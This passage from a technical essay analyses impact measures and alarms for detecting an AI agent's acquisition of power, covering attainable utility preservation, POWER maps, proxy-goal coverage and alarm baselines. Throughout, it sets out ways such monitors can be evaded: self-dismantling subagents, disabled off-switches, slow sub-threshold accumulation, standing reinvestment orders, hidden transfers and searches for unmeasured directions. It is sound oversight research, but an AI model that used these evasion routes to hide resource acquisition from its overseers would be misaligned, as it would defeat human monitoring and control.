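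$$V^*_R(s') - V^*_R(s) \le \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent in $s$ can always go to $s'$ within $k$ steps and then do whatever is best from there, so it loses at most $k$ steps of reward. At $\gamma = 0.996$ and $k = 10$, this loss is at most 9.8 on a scale that goes up to 250. If an agent could rent a thousand servers in ten steps at any time, renting them would raise attainable value by less than 4% of the maximum on every possible goal.

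Turner and colleagues present this insensitivity as an advantage because it lets the agent move a crate and put it back for little penalty. It didn't hinder the method in SafeLife, where most of the damage was difficult to reverse. It matters more for resources that an agent can obtain whenever it likes, such as the milling machine that is always for sale.

In a note added to *Attainable Utility Preservation* in 2021, Turner wrote that proxy values reflect side effects when an agent physically interacts with nearby objects, but may not when the side effects happen far away, such as on the other side of the world. He expected AUP to have trouble with agents that have no body. One example would be a software agent that acquires accounts and machines in distant data centres.

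### Maps of average power

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, came closer to measuring power itself. They drew reward functions at random, giving each state an independent reward between 0 and 1, and trained an agent to act optimally for each function. They averaged the results to get the agent's POWER in each state. They later released their software as POWERplay.

One of their worlds was a maze with 31 open squares. With one agent, a map shows the agent's POWER on each square. They also put two agents in the maze, which gives $31 \times 31 = 961$ combinations of positions. The first agent, representing a human, learned its behaviour without an optimised rival. The second, representing an AI, then learned the best response to the first agent's behaviour.

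The map depends strongly on how far ahead the agent looks. At $\gamma = 0.01$, when almost nothing counts except the next step, a lone agent had the most POWER at junctions, where it could move in several directions. At $\gamma = 0.99$, both agents generally had more POWER near the centre of the maze, which is close to everything else. A proxy set also needs a discount factor, and that choice affects which positions look powerful.

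When Harris and simonsdsuo stopped the two agents from occupying the same square, the AI had the most POWER at $\gamma = 0.99$ in positions from which it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage emerged fairly abruptly somewhere above $\gamma = 0.9$. Below that, being able to block the corridor didn't visibly increase the AI's POWER. At 0.9, a reward loses half its weight in about seven steps. An evaluator using proxy goals with horizons no longer than that would have missed the AI's ability to confine the human.

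These maps fit the idea that power is useful for many goals, but an average can't show how many goals became easier to achieve. In an empty three-by-three grid with nine goals, each of which is to stay on a different square, an agent has more power on average in the centre than in a corner. Yet the centre is closer than the corner to only four of the nine squares. It is equally close to four others and farther from the corner square itself. An evaluator who picked one of these goals at random would see the gain less than half the time.

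Moving through a maze almost always involves this kind of trade-off, since moving towards one square means moving away from another, while gaining money involves less of one, or none. The mazes may therefore understate how closely attainable values move together when an agent gains resources, but they can't test this because they contain no resources.

Harris and simonsdsuo compared the POWER of the two agents across all combinations of positions and found a negative correlation, even though the agents' goals were unrelated. When the agents could share a square, the correlation was −0.54 at $\gamma = 0.1$ and −0.32 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Positions that are good for one agent therefore tend to be bad for the other. An evaluator can't infer from this whether one agent's attainable values for kitchens and boats rise together.

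They say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. They also note that real rewards are sparser than the ones they sampled and often follow power laws, with a few outcomes worth far more than the rest. Under such rewards, a new option is more likely to make no difference.

### A direct test

An experiment could measure the agreement between goals directly. It would need a world where an agent can accumulate resources, such as a simulated version of the workshop with money, machines and hired help. For each of many possible actions, the researchers would calculate the signed change in attainable value for several hundred goals. Some actions would give the agent general resources, ranging from 1% to many times what it already had. Others would be ordinary work or narrow improvements, like the jig for chair legs.

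For each action they could report how far the goals agree:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\left|\text{average change}\right|}{\text{average absolute change}}.$$

When the goals are a random sample, the numerator estimates the change in power, and AUP bases its penalty on the denominator. *Attainable Utility Preservation* notes that the average penalty can't be smaller than the change in power, so the ratio is never more than 1. It equals 1 when no two goals move in opposite directions, and 0 when gains and losses cancel. The milling machine, which raised all three proxy goals by 0.30, scores 1. Moving from the toy building to the flexible one scores 1/2, because it raised attainable value by 1/6 on average while the average absolute change was 1/3. Moving from the corner of the three-by-three grid to the centre scores about 0.57 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

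Agreement alone wouldn't be enough, because a change that affects one goal and leaves the others untouched also scores 1. The researchers would also need to report the share of goals whose attainable value rose, and by how much. They could also use five goals to predict the average change on all the others, as an evaluator with a short list has to do. Actions that prevent shutdown should have their own category, since they will change attainable value in the same direction for every goal that requires the agent to be on.

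If the common-currency argument is right, changes in the attainable values of a few goals should forecast changes in the rest well when the agent gains money or machines, and poorly when it makes a jig. If the forecasts were good only for very large gains, we could still use random goals to detect a takeover, but not the small purchases leading up to it.

A second stage would add an agent with a reason to hide its gains. No experiment so far has given the agent parts to build a subagent or a way to restrict its own future actions. Even so, agents exploited gaps in the measurement when a level contained one. The one-step agent disabled its off-switch for almost no penalty, and agents whose effects were measured against a world in which they had never acted put the vase back on the conveyor belt. To test Armstrong's objection, researchers could reward an agent for accumulating resources while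 keeping its measured values flat, give it the parts to build a subagent, and count separately what the agent and subagent end up controlling.

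## How many goals it takes to cover an agent's options

The number of proxy goals an evaluator needs depends on what the measurement has to guarantee. About a thousand random goals are enough to estimate an agent's power in one situation. But if the agent's options can vary in ten independent ways, it can take at least 41,000 goals to guarantee that any ability that grows by more than about 8% changes attainable value for at least one goal. These figures follow from the definitions of attainable value and power and from standard results in probability and geometry. They assume that the evaluator can calculate attainable values exactly, so a real proxy set would do worse.

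### Estimating average power

Power is an average over goals, so an evaluator can estimate it from a random sample of them. Suppose the evaluator scales attainable values to lie between 0 and 1, draws $n$ goals independently from the distribution that defines power, and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities, limits the chance of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ to at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With 1,060 goals, the chance of an error larger than 0.05 is at most 1%. The number of goals needed doesn't depend on how many states the world has, just as the sample size for an opinion poll barely depends on the size of the country.

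An agent may compare many plans, though, and a fixed sample of goals will underestimate the power that some of them bring. An agent looking for plans with low measured power would tend to find those. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024), in course notes on machine learning, deal with the same problem for someone who tests many classifiers on one set of data. They use the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. For $N$ situations and a total chance of failure $\delta$, this gives

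$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With the same error and 1% chance of failure, 3,823 goals are enough for a million situations. Each tenfold increase in the number of situations adds only about 460 goals. An agent with five actions has about $8 \times 10^{69}$ possible 100-step action sequences, and about 33,250 goals are enough for all of them. The guarantee holds even if the agent knows the goals and picks the most underestimated sequence, as long as the evaluator draws the goals without regard to the particular sequences.

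Including plans that react to what the agent observes adds little to the number of goals needed. If the agent also makes one of two possible observations at each step, there are $10^{100}$ possible histories, and about 47,100 goals are enough. A plan's expected result is a weighted average over the histories it can lead to, so if the estimate is accurate for every history, it is accurate for every plan.

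To detect acquisition, the evaluator has to compare two situations, and if each estimate can be wrong by 0.05, the difference can be wrong by 0.1. The milling machine, which raised attainable value by 0.30 on each of three goals, would stand out if it did the same for most others, but a purchase that raised the average by 0.03 might go undetected. Reducing the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many goals, or about 106,000 for a single situation. In the SafeLife experiments, estimating attainable value for one goal took a million training steps, so at that rate 1,060 goals would take about a billion.

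### What a few goals leave unmeasured

An evaluator can estimate average power accurately and still miss a gain that affects only one goal in a thousand, as in the earlier example of access to a bank. A sample of 1,060 goals has about a 65% chance of including at least one affected goal, and a sample of 4,603 has a 99% chance, but the evaluator would have to look at the goals individually. If the gain affects one goal in a billion, a 99% chance requires 4.6 billion goals.

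Geometry gives a way to ask about all goals at once. Turner and colleagues describe each policy by how often it visits each state, counting later visits for less. If $\mathbf{f}$ lists these discounted visits and $\mathbf{r}$ lists the reward for each state, the policy's value is $\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{r}$, and attainable value is the maximum over the policies available from state $s$:

$$V^*_R(s) = \max_{\mathbf{f}\in\mathcal{F}(s)} \mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{r}.$$

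This is easier to picture with two quantities, such as how many chairs and how many boats the workshop delivers. Each policy is a point on a map, with more chairs to the east and more boats to the north. Each goal is a direction. A goal that rewards only chairs points east, one that rewards chairs and boats equally points north-east, and one that rewards fewer boats points south. If all the goals have the same total weight, a goal's attainable value is how far the set of achievable points extends in its direction. The set has no dents, because an agent that can reach two points can also reach any point between them, on average, by choosing at random between the two policies.

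An evaluator with a finite list of goals knows how far the set extends in a few directions. Suppose the set is a disc of radius 1 and the evaluator has $n$ evenly spaced goals. Each measurement corresponds to a straight line that touches the disc, and the lines together form a polygon around it. The set can grow to fill the whole polygon without changing any measured value. The corners are at a distance of

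$$\frac{1}{\cos(\pi/n)}$$

from the centre. With three goals this is 2, so the agent can double its attainable value for a goal that points at a corner. The undetected gain falls to 41% with four goals, 8% with eight and 2% with sixteen. With only two goals, pointing in opposite directions, the lines are parallel and the set can grow without limit between them.

Average power can rise undetected too. *From Circles to Convex Bodies* (Hoehner, 2025), a survey of how well flat-sided shapes can approximate curved ones, describes mean width, which is twice the average distance a shape extends over all directions. For a flat shape, mean width equals the perimeter divided by $\pi$, so when the disc grows to fill the polygon, the average distance rises from 1 to $(n/\pi)\tan(\pi/n)$. With three goals, the agent's average attainable value could rise by 65% while all three measurements stayed the same.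 With eight goals, the undetected rise is at most 5.5%.

A disc is an unfavourable case for the evaluator. Hoehner explains that the best approximations put more of their flat sides where a shape is most curved, but a disc is equally curved everywhere. If the workshop could instead deliver from 0 to 1 chairs and from 0 to 1 boats a day, in any combination, its options would form a square. Four goals (more chairs, fewer chairs, more boats and fewer boats) would detect every expansion, because any point outside the square is beyond one of its sides.

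In a world with finitely many states and actions, some finite proxy set gives complete coverage in this sense. Turner and colleagues' set of policies is finite, so the set of options those policies create has finitely many flat sides, and the evaluator needs one goal for each side. But with 16 states and five actions there are already about 150 billion policies, and the number of sides can be very large. The evaluator would also need a new list of goals whenever the set of options changed shape.

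### Ten dimensions

Most agents' options vary in more than two ways. Hare and Sun (2025), in *On the Computation of Cosine Measures in High Dimensions*, study a quantity that measures how well a set of directions covers a space. They need it for optimisation algorithms that search by trying a fixed set of directions, but it also answers the evaluator's question. If the goals are directions $u_1,\dots,u_n$ of length 1, their *cosine measure* is

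$$\text{cm} = \min_{\|v\|=1}\;\max_i\; v\cdot u_i.$$

The cosine measure (cm) is the cosine of the angle between the direction farthest from all the proxy goals and the proxy goal nearest to it. Hare and Sun prove that the farthest point satisfying $x\cdot u_i \le 1$ for every proxy goal $u_i$ is at distance $1/\text{cm}$ from the origin. If the agent's options begin as a ball of radius 1, $1/\text{cm}$ is the highest value it could reach for any goal without changing a measurement.

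This growth is limited only if every direction is less than 90 degrees from some goal, which takes at least $d+1$ goals in $d$ dimensions. With ten goals in ten dimensions, some ability could grow indefinitely. With eleven goals, the cosine measure is at most 1/10, so even the best arrangement allows tenfold growth. Twenty goals in ten opposite pairs allow growth by a factor of about 3.2.

The arrangement of the goals matters as well as their number. Suppose ten goals each reward having more of a different thing, and an eleventh rewards having less of everything. These goals allow growth by a factor of about 12.5, according to a formula that Hare and Sun quote. Eleven badly arranged goals can satisfy the 90-degree condition and still allow arbitrarily large growth.

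To limit undetected growth to 8%, the evaluator needs a goal within 22.5 degrees of every direction. The possible directions form the surface of a sphere, and each goal covers a round cap on it. In ten dimensions, a cap of this size covers about 1/41,200 of the surface, so the evaluator needs at least about 41,200 goals. *Spherical Discrepancy Minimization and Algorithmic Lower Bounds for Covering the Sphere* (2019) reports that, except in extreme cases, 60 years of work had produced no better lower bound than this comparison of areas.

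The true number is higher, because round caps have to overlap. A bound given in *On some covering problems in geometry* (2014) implies that about 3 million goals are enough. The paper also mentions a sharper bound by Dumer, which would reduce this to about 400,000 if it is already accurate in so few dimensions.

| Dimensions | Growth allowed by the best $d+1$ goals | Growth allowed by $d$ opposite pairs | Goals needed for an 8% limit |
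|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 1.4 times | 8 |
| 3 | 3 times | 1.7 times | at least 27 |
| 5 | 5 times | 2.2 times | at least 237 |
| 10 | 10 times | 3.2 times | at least 41,000 |
| 20 | 20 times | 4.5 times | at least 870 million |

Tightening the limit on undetected growth also takes many more goals in higher dimensions. Dudley showed that the number of flat sides needed to approximate any convex set of options to within $\varepsilon$ grows at most in proportion to $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)/2}$. *Optimal Area-Sensitive Bounds for Polytope Approximation* (2023) notes that this bound cannot be improved for a ball, except by constant factors. Reducing the undetected growth to a quarter therefore takes twice as many goals in two dimensions but 512 times as many in ten.

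In very high dimensions, even an enormous list of goals may allow large gains. *Hardness of approximation of centered convex bodies by polytopes* (2026) proves that for some shapes in $n$ dimensions, $N$ flat sides leave a gap of at least a constant times $n/\log N$. In 1,000 dimensions, going from a billion goals to a trillion reduces this factor only from 48 to 36, ignoring the constant. Shapes that are symmetric about their centre are easier to approximate, with a factor of about $\sqrt{n/\log N}$.

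### How much of the space matters

These numbers apply to an agent whose options could expand in any direction. In Turner and colleagues' model, the number of dimensions is one less than the number of states, which would make full coverage infeasible in a realistic world. But the common-currency argument is in effect a claim about the directions in which options grow. In Tarsney's stronger case, where options grow in every direction at once, one goal is enough. If all the ways of gaining power vary in only three dimensions, the table's lower bound for an 8% limit is 27 goals instead of 41,000.

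An agent's score also cannot grow without limit. Turner and colleagues show that every policy's discounted visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so an agent gets the highest possible score by spending every step in the state with the highest reward. But if an evaluator has no goal near the relevant direction, the agent's ability there could still rise from almost nothing to that maximum without changing any measured value.

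An evaluator could save effort by considering only goals that reward having more of something. In ten dimensions, only one direction in 1,024 has no negative weights, so the comparison of areas no longer shows that the evaluator needs 41,000 goals. Limiting undetected growth to 8% would still take at least 120 goals. There are 120 ways to choose three things out of ten, and each choice gives a goal that rewards those three equally. Any two of these goals are at least 48 degrees apart, so no proxy goal can be within 22.5 degrees of both.

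Using only goals that reward having more of things shortens the list, but it can miss an agent's power to prevent things. If the workshop agent learned how to cut off a rival's supply of timber, the clearest sign would be a higher attainable value for the goal that the rival makes fewer chairs. The shorter list doesn't include that goal.

### Random directions

Random goals can leave a whole direction unmeasured, and Wendel's formula gives the probability that this happens. The formula applies when the distribution of goals is symmetric, meaning each goal is as likely as its opposite. Rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 satisfy this once the evaluator subtracts 1/2 from each. This lowers every policy's value by the same amount, so it doesn't affect changes in attainable value.

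Random goals can leave a direction unmeasured, meaning that it is at least 90 degrees from all of them. *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) gives the chance of this for $N$ goals in $d$ dimensions as the chance of getting at most $d-1$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. For thirty random goals, the number in each gridworld trial, the chance would be 3% in ten dimensions, 50% in fifteen and 97% in twenty.

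*Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull of a random sample* (2021) explains that $2d$ goals give an even chance of avoiding such a gap. The probability changes sharply around this number. In 1,000 dimensions, 1,900 random goals almost certainly leave an unmeasured direction, while 2,100 do so only about 1.5% of the time. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) shows that the formula is nearly exact even for much cruder random goals, such as giving every state a reward of 1 or −1.

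A random list that passes this test may still allow a great deal of growth in some directions, but it covers most directions efficiently. If an evaluator draws enough random goals for the total area of their caps to equal the area of the sphere, which takes about 41,200 goals in the ten-dimensional example, each direction has a 63% chance of being within 22.5 degrees of a goal. *On the Optimality of Random Partial Sphere Coverings in High Dimensions* (Hoehner and Kur, 2025) proves that, for caps arranged in opposite pairs, random placement is as good as any other in the high-dimensional limit, provided the number of caps doesn't grow too quickly with the dimension.

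About 190,000 random goals would cover 99% of directions in ten dimensions, and another 190,000 would cover 99% of the remainder. This coverage is good enough if an agent's gains in power fall in arbitrary directions, but not if the agent searches for the remaining gaps.

The evaluator can search for gaps too. Hare and Sun propose picking a direction at random, calculating the farthest point in that direction that the existing goals allow, and repeating this many times, keeping the most distant point. The evaluator could then add a goal pointing towards that point. A new goal improves the cosine measure only if it is closer to the centre of the largest gap than the existing goals are. But the search can't rule out a larger gap. Calculating the cosine measure exactly, or even approximating it to within a constant factor, is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known that works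 in every case.

### Counting the goals that improve

Averages have another weakness, which affects agents that already have many options. Suppose an agent can bring about any of $k$ outcomes, each with an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The best reward available to it averages

$$\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

This is 1/2 for one outcome and 2/3 for two, as in the lease example, and approaches 1 as the number of outcomes grows. Each row of this table describes a tenfold expansion.

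| Outcomes before | Outcomes after | Rise in average attainable value | Goals that improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.409 | 90% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.081 | 90% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.009 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.0009 | 90% |

Once an agent has 19 options, its average attainable value is 0.95, so later acquisitions can raise the average by at most 0.05, and an alarm that requires a larger rise would never go off again. The share of goals that improve doesn't shrink in this way, because it equals the proportion of outcomes that are new. In a proxy set of 30 random goals, about 27 will improve after any tenfold expansion of the agent's options.

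For an agent that already has many options, counting the goals whose attainable value rises is therefore a better way to detect expansion than averaging the rises. The count also depends less on how the evaluator draws the rewards. The 90% figure is the same for any continuous distribution because it depends only on which outcome ranks highest, but the average rise varies with the distribution. If rewards follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, for example, going from 100 options to 1,000 raises average attainable value from 5.2 to 7.5, and the average would keep growing without limit as more options were added.

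The advantage depends on accurate measurement. In the expansion from 100 options to 1,000, the goals that improve gain about 0.01 each. If the evaluator's estimates are typically wrong by 0.05, many of those goals will appear to have fallen, and many unaffected goals will appear to have risen. Counting also gives a negligible gain the same weight as a huge one. An evaluator with accurate estimates could keep some information about size by tracking how far each goal falls short of the maximum. In this example, the average shortfall drops from 1/101 to 1/1,001, a nearly tenfold reduction that is easy to see on a logarithmic scale.

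### Searching for a plan that every goal misses

A capable agent might look through an enormous number of plans, so even a rare failure of the proxy set could matter. Say that a goal misses a plan if the plan expands the agent's options without raising attainable value for that goal. If each goal misses a fraction $q$ of plans, and the misses are independent, then the expected number of plans out of $M$ that all $n$ goals miss is

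$$M q^n.$$

Suppose each goal misses half of all expansions and the agent considers $10^{12}$ plans. Thirty goals would leave about 931 plans undetected. Forty would leave 0.9 on average, and 47 would reduce the chance that any plan goes undetected to below 1%. Under these assumptions the evaluator has the advantage, because the agent has to search about a thousand times as many plans to make up for ten more goals.

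It takes more goals to cover an agent's options when each goal misses more expansions. If each goal misses 90% of expansions, it takes 263 goals to bring the expected number of undetected plans below one. If each misses 99%, as random goals do when an agent expands from 1,000 outcomes to 1,010, it takes 2,750, which is still far fewer than full coverage of ten dimensions requires.

Independence is the weak assumption. Some expansions are broad and raise attainable value for almost any goal, while others are narrow and raise it for very few. Suppose the share of goals that miss a plan is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Each goal still misses half of all plans on average, but the chance that all $n$ miss the same plan is now

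$$\int_0^1 q^n\,dq = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Thirty goals would then leave about 32 billion of the $10^{12}$ plans undetected, instead of 931, and ten more goals would detect only about a quarter of those. An evaluator who knew only that each goal misses half of all plans couldn't tell these two cases apart. The evaluator would also need to measure how often different goals miss the same plans.

Drawing new goals after the agent has chosen a plan helps much more if misses are independent than if the share of goals that miss a plan varies as above. With independent misses, a plan that escaped 30 goals has less than one chance in a billion of escaping 30 new ones. With a varying share, a plan that escaped the first 30 is probably a narrow one that most goals miss, and it has a 51% chance of escaping the next 30. Neither calculation covers plans built to miss every goal, such as those with a subagent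 that dismantles itself, because those misses don't happen by chance.

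## Whether an alarm can separate expansion from ordinary work

Even if a proxy set registered every gain in power, the evaluator would still have to separate expansion from ordinary work, which also increases the agent's power. When the workshop agent delivers a chair, the customer pays, and the money makes kitchens, boats and toys easier to build. To halt the agent when it expands, but not whenever it does its job, the evaluator must make several choices, the most basic being what to compare the agent's attainable values with.

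### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, because the evaluator calculates its attainable values once and doesn't have to predict what would have happened otherwise. But a fall in the price of timber would also raise the agent's attainable values and could set off the alarm. When used in a penalty, this baseline can also encourage the agent to interfere. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of experiments on such penalties, reports this in a level where a person is about to eat some sushi. The agent gets in the way because eating the sushi would make the world differ from its starting state.

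Comparing the actual world with one in which the agent never acted keeps a fall in timber prices from affecting the reading, because timber would have become cheaper there too. Armstrong and Levinstein define this second world precisely by sending the signal that switches on their AI along a wire and through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Every outcome then has a definite probability given that the AI stayed off. An evaluator of attainable value has to use an agent that is running but idle as its comparison instead, since an agent that is off can't achieve anything. But Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that even an idle agent's presence can influence the world.

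The imagined world also becomes harder to predict as time passes. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and that vote decides an election. They don't want this to count as a high impact, since many small events could have swung such a close result. They propose comparing probabilities instead of particular histories. Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that had implemented this. Attainable value is an average over chance events, so it already partly implements the proposal, provided that the evaluator's model treats the election as uncertain in both worlds.

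AUP's comparison with one step of inaction avoids interference and needs only a short prediction, but it makes the effects of earlier actions part of the default. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) describes an agent driving along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. Once the agent has accelerated, doing nothing will carry it through the light. If the evaluator predicts far enough ahead, the penalty for accelerating includes the collision, but the agent receives that penalty whether or not it later brakes. After accelerating, it gets no further penalty for running the light, and it might get one for braking.

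The equivalent for resource acquisition is a standing order. If the workshop agent sets up an account that automatically reinvests profits in new machines, all the later growth happens by default. The evaluator can detect that growth only at the step when the agent opens the account, and only if it predicts far enough ahead.

Longer predictions cause a different problem, because AUP assumes the agent does nothing after its first action. Lindner and colleagues object that such an agent can't plan the later steps an action requires, such as landing after a jump. If the workshop agent bought a machine on credit, the prediction would show it missing every payment and losing the machine, so the evaluator might detect no gain.

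Doing nothing isn't always neutral, either. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a motorway, where inaction would probably cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that following the road would be a better default, but that such defaults are hard to define without referring to the task. In a comment on Vika's essay, Turner proposed training a less capable policy to represent what normally happens, and comparing the agent with it.

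The most promising baseline for separating expansion from ordinary work is the performance of a routine manager, who fills orders and replaces worn tools. Suppose this manager would raise the workshop's attainable values by 0.4% in a week. If the agent raises them by 2.4%, the evaluator can treat the other two percentage points as expansion. Someone still has to decide what counts as routine, and if the routine includes steady growth, the evaluator won't count similar growth by the agent as expansion.

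### Slow accumulation

Suppose that the alarm goes off when an action raises attainable value by more than 2% compared with doing nothing. Every day the workshop agent finds an unexpected bargain, available only that day, which raises attainable value on every proxy goal by 1%. No purchase ever crosses the threshold, but after 70 of them attainable value has doubled:

$$1.01^{70} \approx 2.01.$$

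With the starting state as the baseline, the rise is 1% after one purchase and 2.01% after two, so the alarm goes off on the second day.

A penalty handles slow growth better than a single-step alarm because it adds up across steps. *Towards a New Impact Measure* argues that an agent can't reduce its total penalty by dividing a plan into smaller steps, since the separate changes always add up to at least the size of the whole change. This is true when the unit of measurement stays fixed. The later version of AUP instead divides each change by current attainable value, so 70 steps of 1%, which roughly double that value, add up to a penalty of 0.70, while doubling it in a single step gives 1.00. Slow growth therefore incurs about 30% less penalty.

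An evaluator can give an alarm a similar record of past changes by adding up the daily differences from inaction. This running total excludes the fall in timber prices, which affects both branches of each comparison, but it includes every purchase and every estimation error. If each day's estimate has an independent error of about 0.1%, the total error after 400 days is about $0.1\% \times \sqrt{400} = 2\%$, which is enough to set off the alarm by itself.

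Adding up only the last 70 days keeps the total error below 1%, while the gains from the purchases total 70%. Even daily errors of 2%, twice the gain from each purchase, would add up to about 17%. These figures assume that the errors are as likely to be high as low. If a model consistently undervalued computing power, it would make the same error every day, and the errors would not cancel when added.

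A running total still can't distinguish bargains from the profits of honest trade. The evaluator could have a person review each alarm and, if the growth is acceptable, make the current level the new baseline. The agent in the example would set off 35 alarms while doubling its attainable value if the threshold were 2%, and seven if it were 10%. The reviewers could then miss large growth, as the single-step alarm does, by approving a series of increases that each look small, so they would also need to see the total growth since the beginning.

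Resources can also accumulate across several agents. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of AIs could have a large impact together even if each one has a low impact. Fifty agents could each buy one machine and put it under the same company's control without any purchase crossing the threshold. To catch this, the evaluator would need a running total for the whole group.

### Gains and losses

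Ordinary work uses up resources. Cutting a stack of timber into chair legs makes it harder for the agent to build boats and toys, because it no longer has the timber. Suppose this lowers average attainable value by 0.05 and the payment for the finished chairs raises it by 0.06. An alarm with a threshold of 0.04 goes off twice for every order if it counts changes in either direction, and once if it counts only gains.

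The evaluator should subtract losses from gains when keeping a running total. Each order then adds 0.01, the actual improvement in the workshop's position. A total that ignored losses would grow by 0.06 per order, and an agent that only turned money into timber and back would seem to be expanding without limit.

Losses are also worth watching, because a large one with no obvious explanation could be a sign of hidden acquisition. The agent's measured attainable values fall if it moves money to an account that the evaluator doesn't count as the agent's, or if it lets a subagent take it apart, as in Armstrong's example.

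However, a single alarm for both gains and losses would flag obedience under some baselines. In the discussion of Vika's essay, Turner noted that if the baseline is the agent's current state, the agent would incur a heavy penalty for letting itself be shut down, since it would lose almost all its attainable value. A separate alarm for losses avoids this problem if it ignores losses that the operators cause.

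### One alarm or thirty

If one proxy goal out of 30 rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the average rises by only 0.013, while the largest change is 0.4. An evaluator who watches the largest change is much more likely to notice this gain, but is in effect running 30 alarms at once. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.99^{30} \approx 26\%.$$

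To bring this back to 1%, the evaluator has to raise the threshold. Suppose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The threshold for each goal then has to be 0.17, but the threshold for the average can be about 0.02 because independent errors mostly cancel. The table gives the chance that each alarm goes off.

| What happens | Alarm on the average | Alarm on the largest gain |
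|---|---|---|
| No real change | 1% | 1% |
| One goal rises by 0.40 | 19% | almost 100% |
| All 30 goals rise by 0.05 | 99.9% | 22% |

An evaluator can run both alarms, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and detect both kinds of gain more than 99% of the time. But the estimates may all come from one model of the world, and then their errors will tend to be correlated. If the correlation between the errors for any two goals is 0.5, the error in the average is almost four times as large as it would be if the errors were independent. If the threshold is raised to keep false alarms at 1%, the alarm on the average would then detect the broad gain only about 18% of the time.

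The calculation also counts an alarm as false only if measurement error caused it. If chairs are in the proxy set, a better jig will set off an alarm based on the largest gain, and so would access to a bank if it showed up in only one goal. No rule for combining the numbers can distinguish these two cases, so a person has to check which goal rose and why.

### The impact of one paperclip

The thresholds so far have been arbitrary. A fixed number is unlikely to suit every agent, because average attainable value saturates as an agent's options grow, which makes later gains look small. *Towards a New Impact Measure* proposes a unit of impact instead. The designers build a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip whenever the agent sends it a signal. At each step, the agent estimates how much sending the signal would change its attainable values, and that change counts as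 one unit. The designers then give the agent a budget of a set number of units.

An agent could try to enlarge its budget by making the unit bigger, so the essay proposes penalising any action the agent expects to have this effect. It also suggests setting the unit to the smallest non-zero impact among 50 similar actions, and keeping the smallest value the agent has ever calculated, because the unit should be no larger than the impact of a paperclip. If the unit is zero, the agent must do nothing, and its operators can take it offline.

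An evaluator could set an alarm threshold in the same unit. Suppose making a paperclip changes average attainable value by 0.00001. A chair order that changes it by 0.01 then has an impact of 1,000 units, and the milling machine, which raised it by 0.30, has an impact of 30,000. A threshold of 5,000 units would flag the machine but not the chair order, and it would rescale automatically if the evaluator changed the proxy goals or their time horizon.

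This works only with very accurate estimates. Independent errors of about 0.05 would completely hide the effect of a paperclip. The smallest of 50 estimates would typically be about 0.001, so the threshold of 5,000 units would be higher than any possible reading. After 1,000 steps, the smallest of 50,000 estimates would be about 0.000001, and the threshold would have fallen to about 0.006, where errors alone would often set off the alarm. The unit also has the wrong sign for detecting acquisition, because making a paperclip uses up energy and wire and is therefore a small loss. To detect gains, an evaluator might prefer to use the effect of receiving one coin or one minute of computing time as the unit.

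### Lowering the penalty until the agent is useful

If the measurement is part of the agent's objective, the designers have to choose its weight $\lambda$ instead of a threshold. A natural procedure is to start with a penalty so heavy that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. *Towards a New Impact Measure* recommends the equivalent procedure of starting with a small budget and slowly increasing it. Turner accepted the objection that people might be tempted to keep increasing the budget.

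Whether this is safe depends on how the plans score. Suppose that the workshop agent chooses the plan with the highest reward minus $\lambda$ times its impact, and has three plans:

| Plan | Reward | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Fill this year's orders | 0.5 | 10 |
| Take control of the region's timber supply | 1 | 110 |

Filling the orders becomes better than doing nothing when $\lambda$ falls below $0.5/10 = 0.05$. Taking control of the timber becomes better than filling the orders when $\lambda$ falls below $(1-0.5)/(110-10) = 0.005$. Designers who lower the weight $\lambda$ gradually will therefore see useful work first, and can lower it by another factor of ten before the agent becomes dangerous.

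Now suppose that the dangerous plan has an impact of only 15. It becomes better than doing nothing when $\lambda$ falls below $1/15$, or about 0.067, and at that point filling the orders is still worse than doing nothing. The agent goes directly from idleness to seizing the timber supply, and there is no weight at which it prefers to fill the orders. This is the sudden jump that Armstrong and Levinstein feared. With three plans like these, the reasonable one is best at some weight only if

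$$\frac{I_{\text{dangerous}}}{I_{\text{reasonable}}} > \frac{u_{\text{dangerous}}}{u_{\text{reasonable}}},$$

where $I$ is impact and $u$ is reward. The more rewarding the dangerous plan is, the more impact the measurement has to assign to it.

Turner proved a more general result for any finite number of plans with rewards between 0 and 1. If every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of the reasonable plans, and the rewards of the reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3, then a reasonable plan will appear first. There is a weight at which a reasonable plan is sure to have appeared, and the designers can reduce the weight to a third of that level before any catastrophic plan can become the best one. Turner acknowledged that people would still have to judge the ratio of impacts informally.

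Lindner and colleagues warn that designers who lower $\lambda$ by a fixed amount each time may skip the safe range. In the first example, where that range runs from 0.05 down to 0.005, steps of 0.1 would take $\lambda$ from 0.1 straight to zero. Repeatedly halving $\lambda$ from a starting value of 1 would bring it to about 0.03, inside the range.

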